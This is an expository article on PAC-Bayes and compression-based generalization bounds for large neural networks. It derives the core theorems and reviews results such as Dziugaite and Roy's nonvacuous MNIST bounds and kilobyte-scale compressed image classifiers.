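# Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes and Compression Bounds for Large Neural Networks

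## What a generalization bound says, and why the old bounds failed for large networks

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the error that a trained model will make on new data from the same source as its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began the theory around 1970, and it gives useful limits for small families of models. For neural networks with millions of weights, it long gave limits above 100%, which are uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Since 2017, researchers have proved limits well below 100% for some large networks, mostly by showing that the network, or one similar to it, has a short description. Many of them take this as support for an old idea that networks generalize because they tend toward simple explanations of the data. How strongly it supports that idea depends on exactly what the theorems state, and the main ones are short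 enough to derive here.

A model, or hypothesis, h maps an input such as an image to a prediction, and a loss function scores the prediction from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong). The theory assumes that the n training examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution and that new examples will come from the same distribution. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the training set, the population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example, and the generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h). A classifier that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 10% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

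Most bounds have the form "population risk is at most empirical risk plus a penalty" and hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, where δ is a small failure probability such as 5%. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns against concluding from this that a particular trained model has low risk with 95% probability, which takes a further step of reasoning. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the worst case or random guessing. For a task with ten equally common classes, a bound of 90% error is vacuous because that is the error rate of random guessing.

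### From one model to a code length

Suppose first that someone picks a single model before seeing any data. Its losses on the training set are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far their average can stray:

P( R(h) − R̂(h) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a penalty of √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), which is about half a percentage point for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A held-out bound applies this same calculation to a test of the finished model on data not used in training, which is why such bounds are so tight.

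Training data are another matter, because the learner looks at them and then picks a model that fits. Among many candidates, some will fit by luck. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. In a finite class of |H| models, the chance that any of them strays by more than ε is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, for every model in the class at once,

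R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This version splits the failure probability δ equally, so each model gets δ/|H|. We can instead choose unequal weights P(h) before seeing the data, as long as they add up to at most 1, and allow model h to fail with probability δP(h). The total failure probability is still at most δ, and the term ln |H| becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for models with large weights. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) states this result for any countable class and treats ln(1/P(h)) as the description length of h. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) uses a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's in the proof but divides δ the same way.

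The step from weights to descriptions rests on Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, review. Take a self-delimiting code, one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If it gives model h a codeword of L(h) bits, the numbers 2^−L(h) sum to at most 1. Conversely, any distribution P gives rise to a code whose lengths match log₂(1/P(h)) to within a bit. So a code agreed before the data are seen is as good as a set of weights, and

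R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This is the basic compression bound. For δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, the size of the training set in the image benchmark CIFAR-10, it gives the following penalties.

| Length of the model's description | Penalty (1 = 100 percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (one model, chosen beforehand) | 0.005 |
| 8,000 bits (1 kB) | 0.24 |
| 36,000 bits (4.5 kB) | 0.50 |
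| 144,000 bits (18 kB) | 1.00 |
| 320,000,000 bits (ten million 32-bit weights) | 47 |

A penalty of 1 already makes the bound vacuous, and the penalty for the network in the last row is 47. Reducing that penalty below one half would require describing the network, or a substitute that does the same job, in about one nine-thousandth of the space. The confidence level matters far less. Lowering the allowed failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million raises the 1 kB penalty only from 23.55 to 23.58 percentage points.

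### From one model to a distribution over models

Thirty-two bits per weight is a wasteful description, since most weights could move a little without changing any prediction. PAC-Bayes theory makes use of that slack. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In place of one model it considers a distribution Q over models, called the posterior, and bounds the average risk of a model drawn from Q. For neural networks this means a stochastic network, whose weights are drawn afresh for each prediction. The role of the code passes to a second distribution P, the prior, which has to be in place before the data arrive. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, offered bounds of this kind as an alternative to the older ones based on the capacity of a whole class. In the 2003 version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all Q:

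R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

Here R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over models drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the theorem reduces to the compression bound, except for the added ln n + 2. At n = 50,000 this addition is about 13 nats, or less than 19 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits).

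The divergence is itself a code length, by the bits-back argument. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), worked it out for neural networks. A sender wants to transmit a noisy network and the correct training labels to a receiver who has the inputs and knows P. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw precise weights w from Q, then sends w in the code built for P, which takes log₂(1/P(w)) bits plus a constant for rounding. The sender then transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the true labels.

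The receiver now has the whole training set and can run the same learning algorithm to get the same Q. From Q and w, the receiver can recover the random bits the sender used to draw w. There are log₂(1/Q(w)) of these bits, plus the same rounding constant. Since they could have carried another message, we subtract them from the number of bits used to send w. The net number of bits, averaged over draws, is the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), which is KL(Q‖P) in bits.

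The reduction is large for a single weight. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A posterior with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 6 bits to the KL divergence. A standard deviation of 0.5 adds less than half a bit, and a posterior equal to the prior adds nothing. But with ten million weights at half a bit each, the penalty at n = 50,000 is still above 5. To bring it below 1, the average weight must add no more than about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits).

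Later versions of the theorem give tighter bounds when the empirical risk is low. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used one by Langford and Seeger in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to obtain the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. It limits the KL divergence between the training and true error rates, treated as the biases of two coins, instead of the difference between them. For a posterior with no training errors whose KL divergence from the prior is equivalent to a 1 kB description, the limit on the true error rate drops from about 24% to about 10.5%. For a single deterministic model, the matching code-length bound is tighter by ln(2√n)/n on the divergence scale, according to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), which is a negligible difference at this sample size.

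### The order of the quantifiers

The prior is chosen before the training set is drawn, and the inequality then holds for all posteriors simultaneously. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* makes this explicit by placing "there exists Q" inside the probability, so the probability that any posterior violates the bound is at most δ.

*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a short proof that shows why the bound holds for all these posteriors at once. For any function φ of the model and any Q, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Let φ be 2n − 1 times the squared generalization gap, with negative gaps counted as zero. The average of exp(φ) under P depends on the training set but not on Q, so a single bound on it works for every Q. Its expected value is at most 2n by Hoeffding's inequality, so by Markov's inequality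 it exceeds 2n/δ with probability at most δ. Thus, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared gap under every Q is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2n − 1), and the average gap is at most the square root of this.

An analyst may train the network by any method, spend weeks looking for a compressed version, and try a thousand posteriors and report the best. The bound stays valid, and McAllester points out that this is true even when the search for a good model was incomplete. But the analyst may not choose the code after training. If that were allowed, the finished network could get a one-bit codeword, and a network that had merely memorized its training set would get an upper bound of about 0.6% on its error. Hinton and van Camp did let the data set the mean and variance of their prior, which they called "a funny kind of prior", and ignored the small number of bits needed to send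 those two values, which a valid bound has to include.

The same freedom limits what a good bound value can prove about training. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may never use, and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. The posterior with the lowest bound does resemble a Bayesian update, because it multiplies P(h) by a factor that shrinks exponentially with h's empirical risk, but the inequality holds equally for posteriors without this form. A short description found after training can legitimately support a certificate, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent, the usual training method, ended up near a model with a short description when so many others fit the data equally well.

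### Why counting weights, or measuring them, did not work

The classical bounds depend on everything an architecture could compute, regardless of what it learned. Their standard measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class of models can produce every possible assignment of two labels. Roughly, the number of examples has to exceed the VC dimension for the bound to be informative. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that for a common type of network with W weights in D layers, the VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WD log(W/D) and WD log W. It therefore grows at least about as fast as the number of weights, and faster in deeper networks. Dziugaite and Roy give an example using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, where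 72 units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous. Those units have 784 × 72 = 56,448 incoming weights, more than the 55,000 training images in their experiments.

From the 1990s on, theorists also tried measuring how large the weights are instead of how many there are. Many believed that the resulting norm-based bounds explained generalization, at least in outline. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated one of the best of these bounds, which uses the path norm, the sum of the absolute products of the weights along all routes from input to output. They trained a network with 600 hidden units to separate two groups of digits. With the usual random starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began, so they shrank the starting weights by a factor of 400. The bound then became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error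 had fallen much below chance. Penalizing the path norm during training helped only at strengths that left the network with 20% to 30% training error. They obtained these results even though they set one constant in the bound to its most favorable value and left out the correction that choosing it this way requires. They add that the result does not rule out a better bound from similar assumptions.

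Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that loose constants were not the only problem with the class-based bounds. They trained standard image classifiers on real data and on a copy with random labels. On CIFAR-10, a version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 86% to 89% with true labels, depending on the training options, and 9.8% with random labels, which is about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories without retuning. The networks also fitted pure noise in place of the images, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Standard methods for preventing overfitting mostly failed, although AlexNet did not converge on random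 labels when training penalized large weights.

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error must give the same value for both Inception networks, since all three are the same. The true gap for the network trained on random labels is 90 points, so the value must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the network that did learn. Considering only the functions that training can reach, rather than everything the architecture can represent, does not solve the problem. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, ordinary training reached the memorizing networks, so even the reachable set is too rich. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, a measure of how much one training example can change the result, because it too takes no account of the labels.

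The compression bound avoids the problem because its penalty depends on the trained model. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and with overwhelming probability no model with a much shorter description reproduces them all. A network that has memorized them therefore has a penalty of about 1.07 or more. For real labels, a shorter description may exist, but finding out requires searching for one.

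### The universal prior and the Occam account

The remaining choice is the code, and the most general answer comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. The universal prior gives a hypothesis h a weight of 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs h. No algorithm can compute K(h) in general, but any compressed file from which a fixed program can restore the model gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses this upper limit. It counts a file of l bits as l ln 2 + 2 ln l nats, where the second term accounts for marking the end of the file. For a file of 8,000 bits, the second term adds about 26 bits.

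Program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every K(h) by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists can neglect this difference as the data grow without limit, but it is harder to neglect when the total budget is 4.5 kB. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and deny that individual models are simple or complex independently of the chosen encoding. A bound is still valid, because the code was fixed beforehand, but "simple" here always means "short in a code that somebody chose", and whoever chose it usually knew a good deal about images and networks.

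One explanation of deep learning, which may be called the Occam account after the maxim of preferring simpler explanations, consists of two claims. The first is that trained networks compute functions with short descriptions. The second is that training selects functions much as Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior would, finding each function that fits the data with a frequency close to its posterior probability. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) relies on evidence for the second claim, a strong correlation between a function's Bayesian probability and the chance that stochastic gradient descent finds it. Yang and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether this style of reasoning suits such large models at all.

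Sterkenburg and colleagues object that even the nonvacuous bounds do not by themselves connect simplicity with generalization. The bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior, and they argue that this is an assumption about the learning problem. The objection seems right if the bounds are meant to explain why networks generalize, but too strong if they are meant to certify a particular model. Once someone has encoded a model with low training error in 4 kB, using a code fixed in advance, we have observed that it is compressible and need not assume it. The theorem does not explain why real data should allow such models.

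Either claim can also hold without the other. A procedure that tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits will find a short function whenever one exists, but it does not sample from a posterior, which would also give probability to many longer programs. Conversely, a perfect Bayesian with a simplicity prior, made to fit 50,000 random labels, would return a function about 166,000 bits long, because nothing much shorter fits. The penalty in a compression bound depends on the function's description length, not on how likely training was to reach it. A low bound is therefore direct evidence only for the first claim, and often only for a compressed or noisy version of the trained network. Evidence for the second claim has to come from comparing the functions training finds with those a Bayesian posterior would favor.

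## First bounds for networks with more weights than examples

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp made the description length of the weights part of the training objective, although they computed no bound from it. They gave each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value, and training adjusted both the mean and the variance. The objective was the number of bits needed to describe these noisy weights plus the number needed to describe the network's errors. A weight with a large variance takes few bits to describe but makes the outputs less accurate, so training keeps high precision only for the weights where it matters for accuracy.

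They tested the method on a problem with little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 properties. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules and tested it on 420 others. Without any penalty, its squared error on the test molecules was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. With the penalty, this fell to 29%, compared with 32% for weight decay, the standard method of penalizing large weights.

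When Hinton and van Camp applied the full penalty from the start, the optimizer settled on a network that ignored its inputs and always output the average. They avoided this by raising the penalty in steps, but the useless network still had the shortest total description of any they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle of minimizing description length, or for their way of describing weights. It is less of a problem for a generalization bound, because a short description limits only the gap between training error and true error. For this network the gap is small, but both errors are large.

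Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, used noisy weights to compute an actual bound. They trained a network in the ordinary way. Then, for one weight at a time, they searched for the noise variance that raised the training error by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points, while the other weights stayed fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once raises the error more, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total increase matched the set amount. They used the resulting distribution as the posterior and a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance for every weight as the prior, then computed the bound with McAllester's theorem.

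Their networks had only two hidden units. One task was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, of which 24 were pure noise. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a public dataset. In both cases the bound was nonvacuous and 100 to 1,000 times lower than the best earlier bound for an ordinary network. Adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy only slightly, by about half a percentage point on ADULT. The paper's title is a warning that the bound applies to a distribution over networks, not to the trained network.

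The network for the synthetic task had about 55 weights, fewer than its 100 examples. The method does not extend to much larger networks because, as Dziugaite and Roy point out, moving any single weight hardly changes the training error when a network has far more weights than it needs. Testing weights one by one therefore gives little information about which ones matter. In an earlier draft, Langford and Caruana had suggested that shifting the weights during the search for variances might tighten the bound. Dziugaite and Roy addressed the problem and followed this suggestion by adjusting all the means and variances together.

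### Gradient descent on the bound

Their task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, using 55,000 training images. They first trained fully connected networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. After 20 passes through the data, the networks made almost no training errors. They then constructed the bound starting from these trained weights.

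The prior is a normal distribution with the same variance λ for every weight, centered at the random initialization w⁰ from which SGD started. This mean is valid because the initialization does not depend on the data. It also gave much better bounds than a mean of zero, which Dziugaite and Roy attribute to symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves the function unchanged, so each function corresponds to a huge number of weight settings, and a code for weights uses extra bits to specify one of them. For a layer of 600 units and a prior with mean zero, the waste could be as much as ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, but nobody knows how to compute the exact saving. The random initialization already favors one ordering, and if SGD mostly preserves it, a prior centered there avoids much of the waste.

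The posterior is a normal distribution with a mean wᵢ and a variance sᵢ for each weight, and with independent noise in different weights. The KL divergence then has a simple formula:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 + ln(λ/sᵢ) ]

The first term penalizes moving a weight away from its starting value. The others penalize precision. Their sum is zero when sᵢ equals λ and grows as sᵢ shrinks below λ.

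Dziugaite and Roy then ran gradient descent on the bound itself. At each step they drew random noise, added it to the weights, and adjusted the means, the variances and λ to reduce the sum of the training loss and the penalty. Because the classification error jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope, they replaced it with the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never below the error. They started from the SGD weights and ran 200,000 steps.

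Dziugaite and Roy could adjust λ during the search, even though the prior must be chosen before seeing the data, because they used a union bound, as Langford and Caruana had. They allowed only the values λ = 0.1 × exp(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the bound for the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the total failure probability. This adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) nats, which is about 12 nats at the value where the search began. At the end, they rounded λ to an allowed value.

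The training error of the stochastic network is an average over infinitely many networks, so it can't be computed exactly. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 150,000 random draws of the weights and added a margin for sampling error. Their bounds hold with probability at least 96.5%, which allows a 2.5% chance of failure from an unlucky training set and a 1% chance from unlucky draws.

### Inverting the KL divergence

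For the final value they did not use the square-root form of the penalty but the theorem by Langford and Seeger. With training error rate q and true error rate p, it reads:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ c

Here c is roughly the KL divergence between posterior and prior, divided by the number of examples. Inverting the inequality means finding the largest p that satisfies it. This has no simple formula, but a few steps of Newton's method give the answer. The square-root form, p ≤ q + √(c/2), follows from the same inequality but is weaker.

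The difference is largest when the training error is near zero. At q = 0 the inequality reduces to −ln(1 − p) ≤ c, so p is at most 1 − exp(−c), which is close to c when c is small. The square-root form gives √(c/2), which is much larger. The gap arises because rare events fluctuate less than common ones. If a fixed classifier has a true error rate of 10%, the probability that it makes no errors on n examples is 0.9ⁿ, or about exp(−0.105n). Hoeffding's inequality, which leads to the square-root form, allows for the larger fluctuations of a fair coin, so it bounds this probability only by exp(−0.02n).

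For the network with one layer of 600 hidden units, c is about 0.094 and the stochastic network's training error is 2.8%. Inversion gives a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root form would give about 24.5%. Dziugaite and Roy still used the square-root form during the search because its slope is useful even where the bound is vacuous.

### The results

| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Training error, stochastic network | Test error, stochastic network | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
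|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

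Random guessing gives 50% error on this task, so all six bounds for true labels are nonvacuous. The smallest network has about six weights per training image, and the largest has 43. The first stochastic network's KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, so describing the network takes less than a kilobyte if the receiver knows the random starting weights. Storing its 471,000 weights at 32 bits each would take almost two megabytes.

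The bounds are still loose compared with held-out bounds for the same task, which are around 3%. The KL divergence would have to fall from 5,144 to about 300 nats to bring the first network's bound down to 5% at the same training error. The bounds also don't identify the better networks. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error and the second-highest bound, although the differences in test error are small.

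In the run with random labels, SGD fitted almost all the labels, as it had in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The bound was vacuous, as it should be for random labels, and the penalty alone came to 1.35. But a penalty that large means the search cannot have found the best posterior. The KL divergence of 201,131 nats is about 290,000 bits, while listing the 55,000 binary labels takes only 55,000 bits. Leaving the posterior equal to the prior would have given about 50% training error, no divergence, and a bound of about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%. The search could also have missed the best posterior for true labels, in which case better bounds exist for the same networks.

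### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low throughout a large region of weights around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly in some directions. Dziugaite and Roy trace the interest in flat minima to Hinton and van Camp and to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Both pairs argued that weights at a flat minimum need less precision and so take fewer bits to describe.

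PAC-Bayes theory quantifies this argument. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, a posterior with large variances still has a low training error, and larger variances (up to λ) reduce the KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Dziugaite's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), describes the result as a formalization of flat minima. However, the bound also increases with distance from the initialization, so a very flat minimum far away can have a worse bound than a sharper one nearby.

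### The network that SGD returned

The bound covers the average error of networks drawn from the optimized posterior. This posterior came from the second optimization, not from SGD, and its means had to move away from the SGD weights to make the bound this tight. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged this limit in a talk that December, writing in their slides that "strictly speaking" the bounds cover "a random perturbation of the SGD solution" (Roy and Džiugaitė, 2017, in *Deep Neural Networks*).

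They also measured how far the center had moved. Of 10,000 networks drawn from the posterior for true labels, none was closer to the center than the SGD network, with distance measured relative to the noise in each weight. The SGD network therefore lies well inside the region that the posterior covers, but it is not a typical draw. With hundreds of thousands of independent weights, nearly all draws lie at almost the same distance from the center, and the SGD network is closer. The theorem also limits only the average error, so individual networks can do worse. On held-out test images, the SGD network had 1.8% error against an average of 3.4%, but the theorem does not imply this. Dziugaite and Roy write that returning from stochastic networks to deterministic ones "may require additional structure".

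The experiment is good but indirect evidence for the Occam account's first claim, about short descriptions. It shows that there are stochastic networks close to the SGD solution with short descriptions and only slightly higher error. Roy and Džiugaitė offer only a caution about the second claim, that SGD performs approximate Bayesian inference. They list it among the proposed explanations of generalization, and reply that no such statement explains generalization until someone shows that the property it names implies generalization under real conditions. They note that being Bayesian does not necessarily imply it.

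*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) examined which parts of the method mattered. Pitas kept the posterior mean fixed at the trained weights, arguing that moving it measures the flatness of a different minimum. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with its original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. On MNIST, centering the prior at the initialization instead of zero made vacuous bounds nonvacuous. With that prior, fitting a separate variance to each weight barely improved the bounds over a single shared variance. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous.

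In Pitas's simplest version, the prior and the posterior have the same variance λ for every weight, so the precision terms in the KL divergence vanish and only ‖w − w⁰‖²/(2λ) remains. This is the squared distance between the initial and trained weights, divided by twice the variance of the noise. Flatness still matters, because λ can be large only if the network tolerates noise, but it is measured by a single number for the whole network. Much of the success on MNIST therefore came from SGD not moving far from its starting point.

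The separate variances may have failed only because the search did not find good values for them. To check, Pitas approximated the loss near the minimum by a quadratic function and solved for the best variances directly. This improved the MNIST bounds by 5% to 10%. Also fitting the prior's variances to the data, which a valid bound does not allow, improved them by about as much again, but they were still far from tight. Pitas concluded that independent noise is itself a serious restriction. If two weights can change together without raising the loss but not separately, a posterior with independent noise must give both a small variance. Allowing correlated noise among the weights of each neuron reduced the estimated penalty by up to about 10% at moderate training errors.

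### Rescaled weights

The value of the bound also depends on how the network represents its function. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But it changes the flatness of the minimum, because noise of a fixed size is now larger relative to the reduced weights. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes how Dinh and colleagues used changes of representation to show that one function can have arbitrarily different values of the common flatness measures.

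*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon et al., 2025) shows that the KL divergence has the same defect. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights, where both weights have mean 1 and variance 1 in the posterior, and mean 0 and variance 1 in the prior. The divergence is 1 nat. Multiplying one posterior weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the stochastic network's predictions unchanged but raises the divergence to 99 nats, and the divergence grows without limit as the factor increases.

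The divergence between the prior and posterior as distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between them as distributions over weights. The bound remains valid with the smaller value, so it would be the ideal one to use, but no one can compute it for real networks. Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence between the weight distributions. They can do this after training because a rescaled posterior is just another posterior. Their algorithm adjusts one hidden unit at a time, and they prove that it converges to the single best rescaling when the prior is a normal distribution with mean zero.

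They tested it on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, and it made some vacuous bounds nonvacuous. These gains are relative to priors with mean zero. The proof of convergence does not cover a prior centered on the initialization, the choice that helped Dziugaite and Roy most, so it may not be possible to combine the two improvements for their full benefit.

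Other researchers have looked for measures of flatness that do not change with the representation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews two earlier approaches based on the geometry of the weight space and notes that neither connects flatness to generalization through a PAC-Bayes bound. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function instead of assuming that flatter is always better. The example with two weights supports this caution, because a large KL divergence between distributions over weights may only reflect an awkward representation of the function. A small one still guarantees a small divergence between the distributions over functions.

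## Image classifiers compressed to a few kilobytes

Pitas's vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 suggest that adding noise to the weights does not shorten a network's description enough for harder images. Another approach is to compress a working network into a short file and use the file's length in a compression bound. Engineers already knew how to shrink networks to fit on phones, and in 2018 two groups of theorists connected that work to generalization.

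### Noise that fades from layer to layer

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, looked for a property of trained networks that makes them compressible. They trained VGG-19, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92.45% accuracy on held-out images. When they added random noise a tenth as large as the input to one layer's input, the noise faded quickly in the later layers. A trained layer strongly amplifies the directions of its real inputs, whereas random noise spreads over all directions and is amplified much less. A network trained on random labels had less of this alignment between layers and inputs.

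Their compression method relies on this stability. Before seeing the data, the analyst draws k random matrices of +1s and −1s for each layer. After training, the analyst records only k numbers per layer, the inner products of its weight matrix with the random matrices. Anyone with the same random matrices can rebuild an approximate layer from these numbers. The error in the rebuilt layer resembles random noise, so the later layers suppress it, and k can be small. If the rebuilt network g has q such numbers with r possible values each, then with high probability

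R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + O( √( q log r / n ) )

Here f is the original network, and R̂_γ(f) is the share of training examples that f either misclassifies or classifies correctly by a margin of at most γ.

The bound uses the training performance of the original network f but applies only to the compressed network g, and Arora and colleagues point out that f itself has no guarantee. The bound is also vacuous in practice. Even without constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, the formula gives about 3.5 million effective parameters for the sixth layer, nearly six times its number of weights, when there are only 50,000 training images. For the twelfth layer it gives 22,735, less than 1% of the layer's 2.4 million weights. This was still a great improvement, because the closest earlier bound based on norms came to about 10¹⁵ on the same scale.

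### The first bound for ImageNet

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed a trained network with existing methods and measured the size of the result. They first pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero in stages while retraining the rest. Then they quantized the surviving weights, replacing each one with a value from a short shared list. The compressed file contains the list, the positions of the surviving weights and the value each one takes.

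Zhou and colleagues compressed LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), to 8.1 KB, keeping 1.5% of its 431,000 weights. A kilobyte in this section is 8,192 bits. The network also tolerated some noise in the remaining weights, which let them subtract 1.9 KB from its size, much as in the bits-back argument. The effective size of 6.2 KB gave an error bound of 46% on MNIST with all ten digits.

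ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 99.9% error. Earlier researchers had compressed SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, to 0.47 MB. Using that size directly in the bound gave an error bound of 98.6%. Zhou and colleagues got a lower bound with MobileNet, another small network, after pruning two-thirds of its weights and reaching an effective size of 350 KB. With noise added to its weights, the network classified 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. The bound was 89% for top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's top five guesses.

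These results depended on a sharper theorem than the square-root form, which would give a bound above 120% for a description of 350 KB, or about 1.6 nats per training image. Zhou and colleagues used a theorem by Olivier Catoni that gives nearly the same values as inverting the KL divergence. The bound is still loose, since the pruned network had only 40% error on validation images before they quantized it and added noise. They suggested that a sharp result would require a network with 10% training error and 30% test error, compressed to 30 KB. The bound for such a network would be about 32%.

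The need to record which weights remain after pruning limits how far this method can compress a network. In LeNet-5, the 6,500 or so remaining weights take 4 bits each, or about 3.2 KB. Most of the other 4.9 KB records their positions.

### Training in a random subspace

A random subspace avoids that cost because anyone can regenerate it from a seed. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, used such subspaces to measure how many adjustable numbers a task needs. They wrote the D weights of a network as

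θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random initialization, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a vector of d numbers. Training adjusts only w, which starts at zero. Their measure, the intrinsic dimension, is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

An artificial example shows why d can be much smaller than D. Suppose 1,000 weights fall into ten groups of 100, and the task requires only that each group have a certain sum. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, and a random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely contains a solution.

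Real tasks had much of the same redundancy. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed only 750 dimensions for MNIST, and a convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed 290. Similar networks needed 9,000 and 2,900 for CIFAR-10. ImageNet required more than 500,000. When Li and colleagues compared 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a dimension to the set of solutions.

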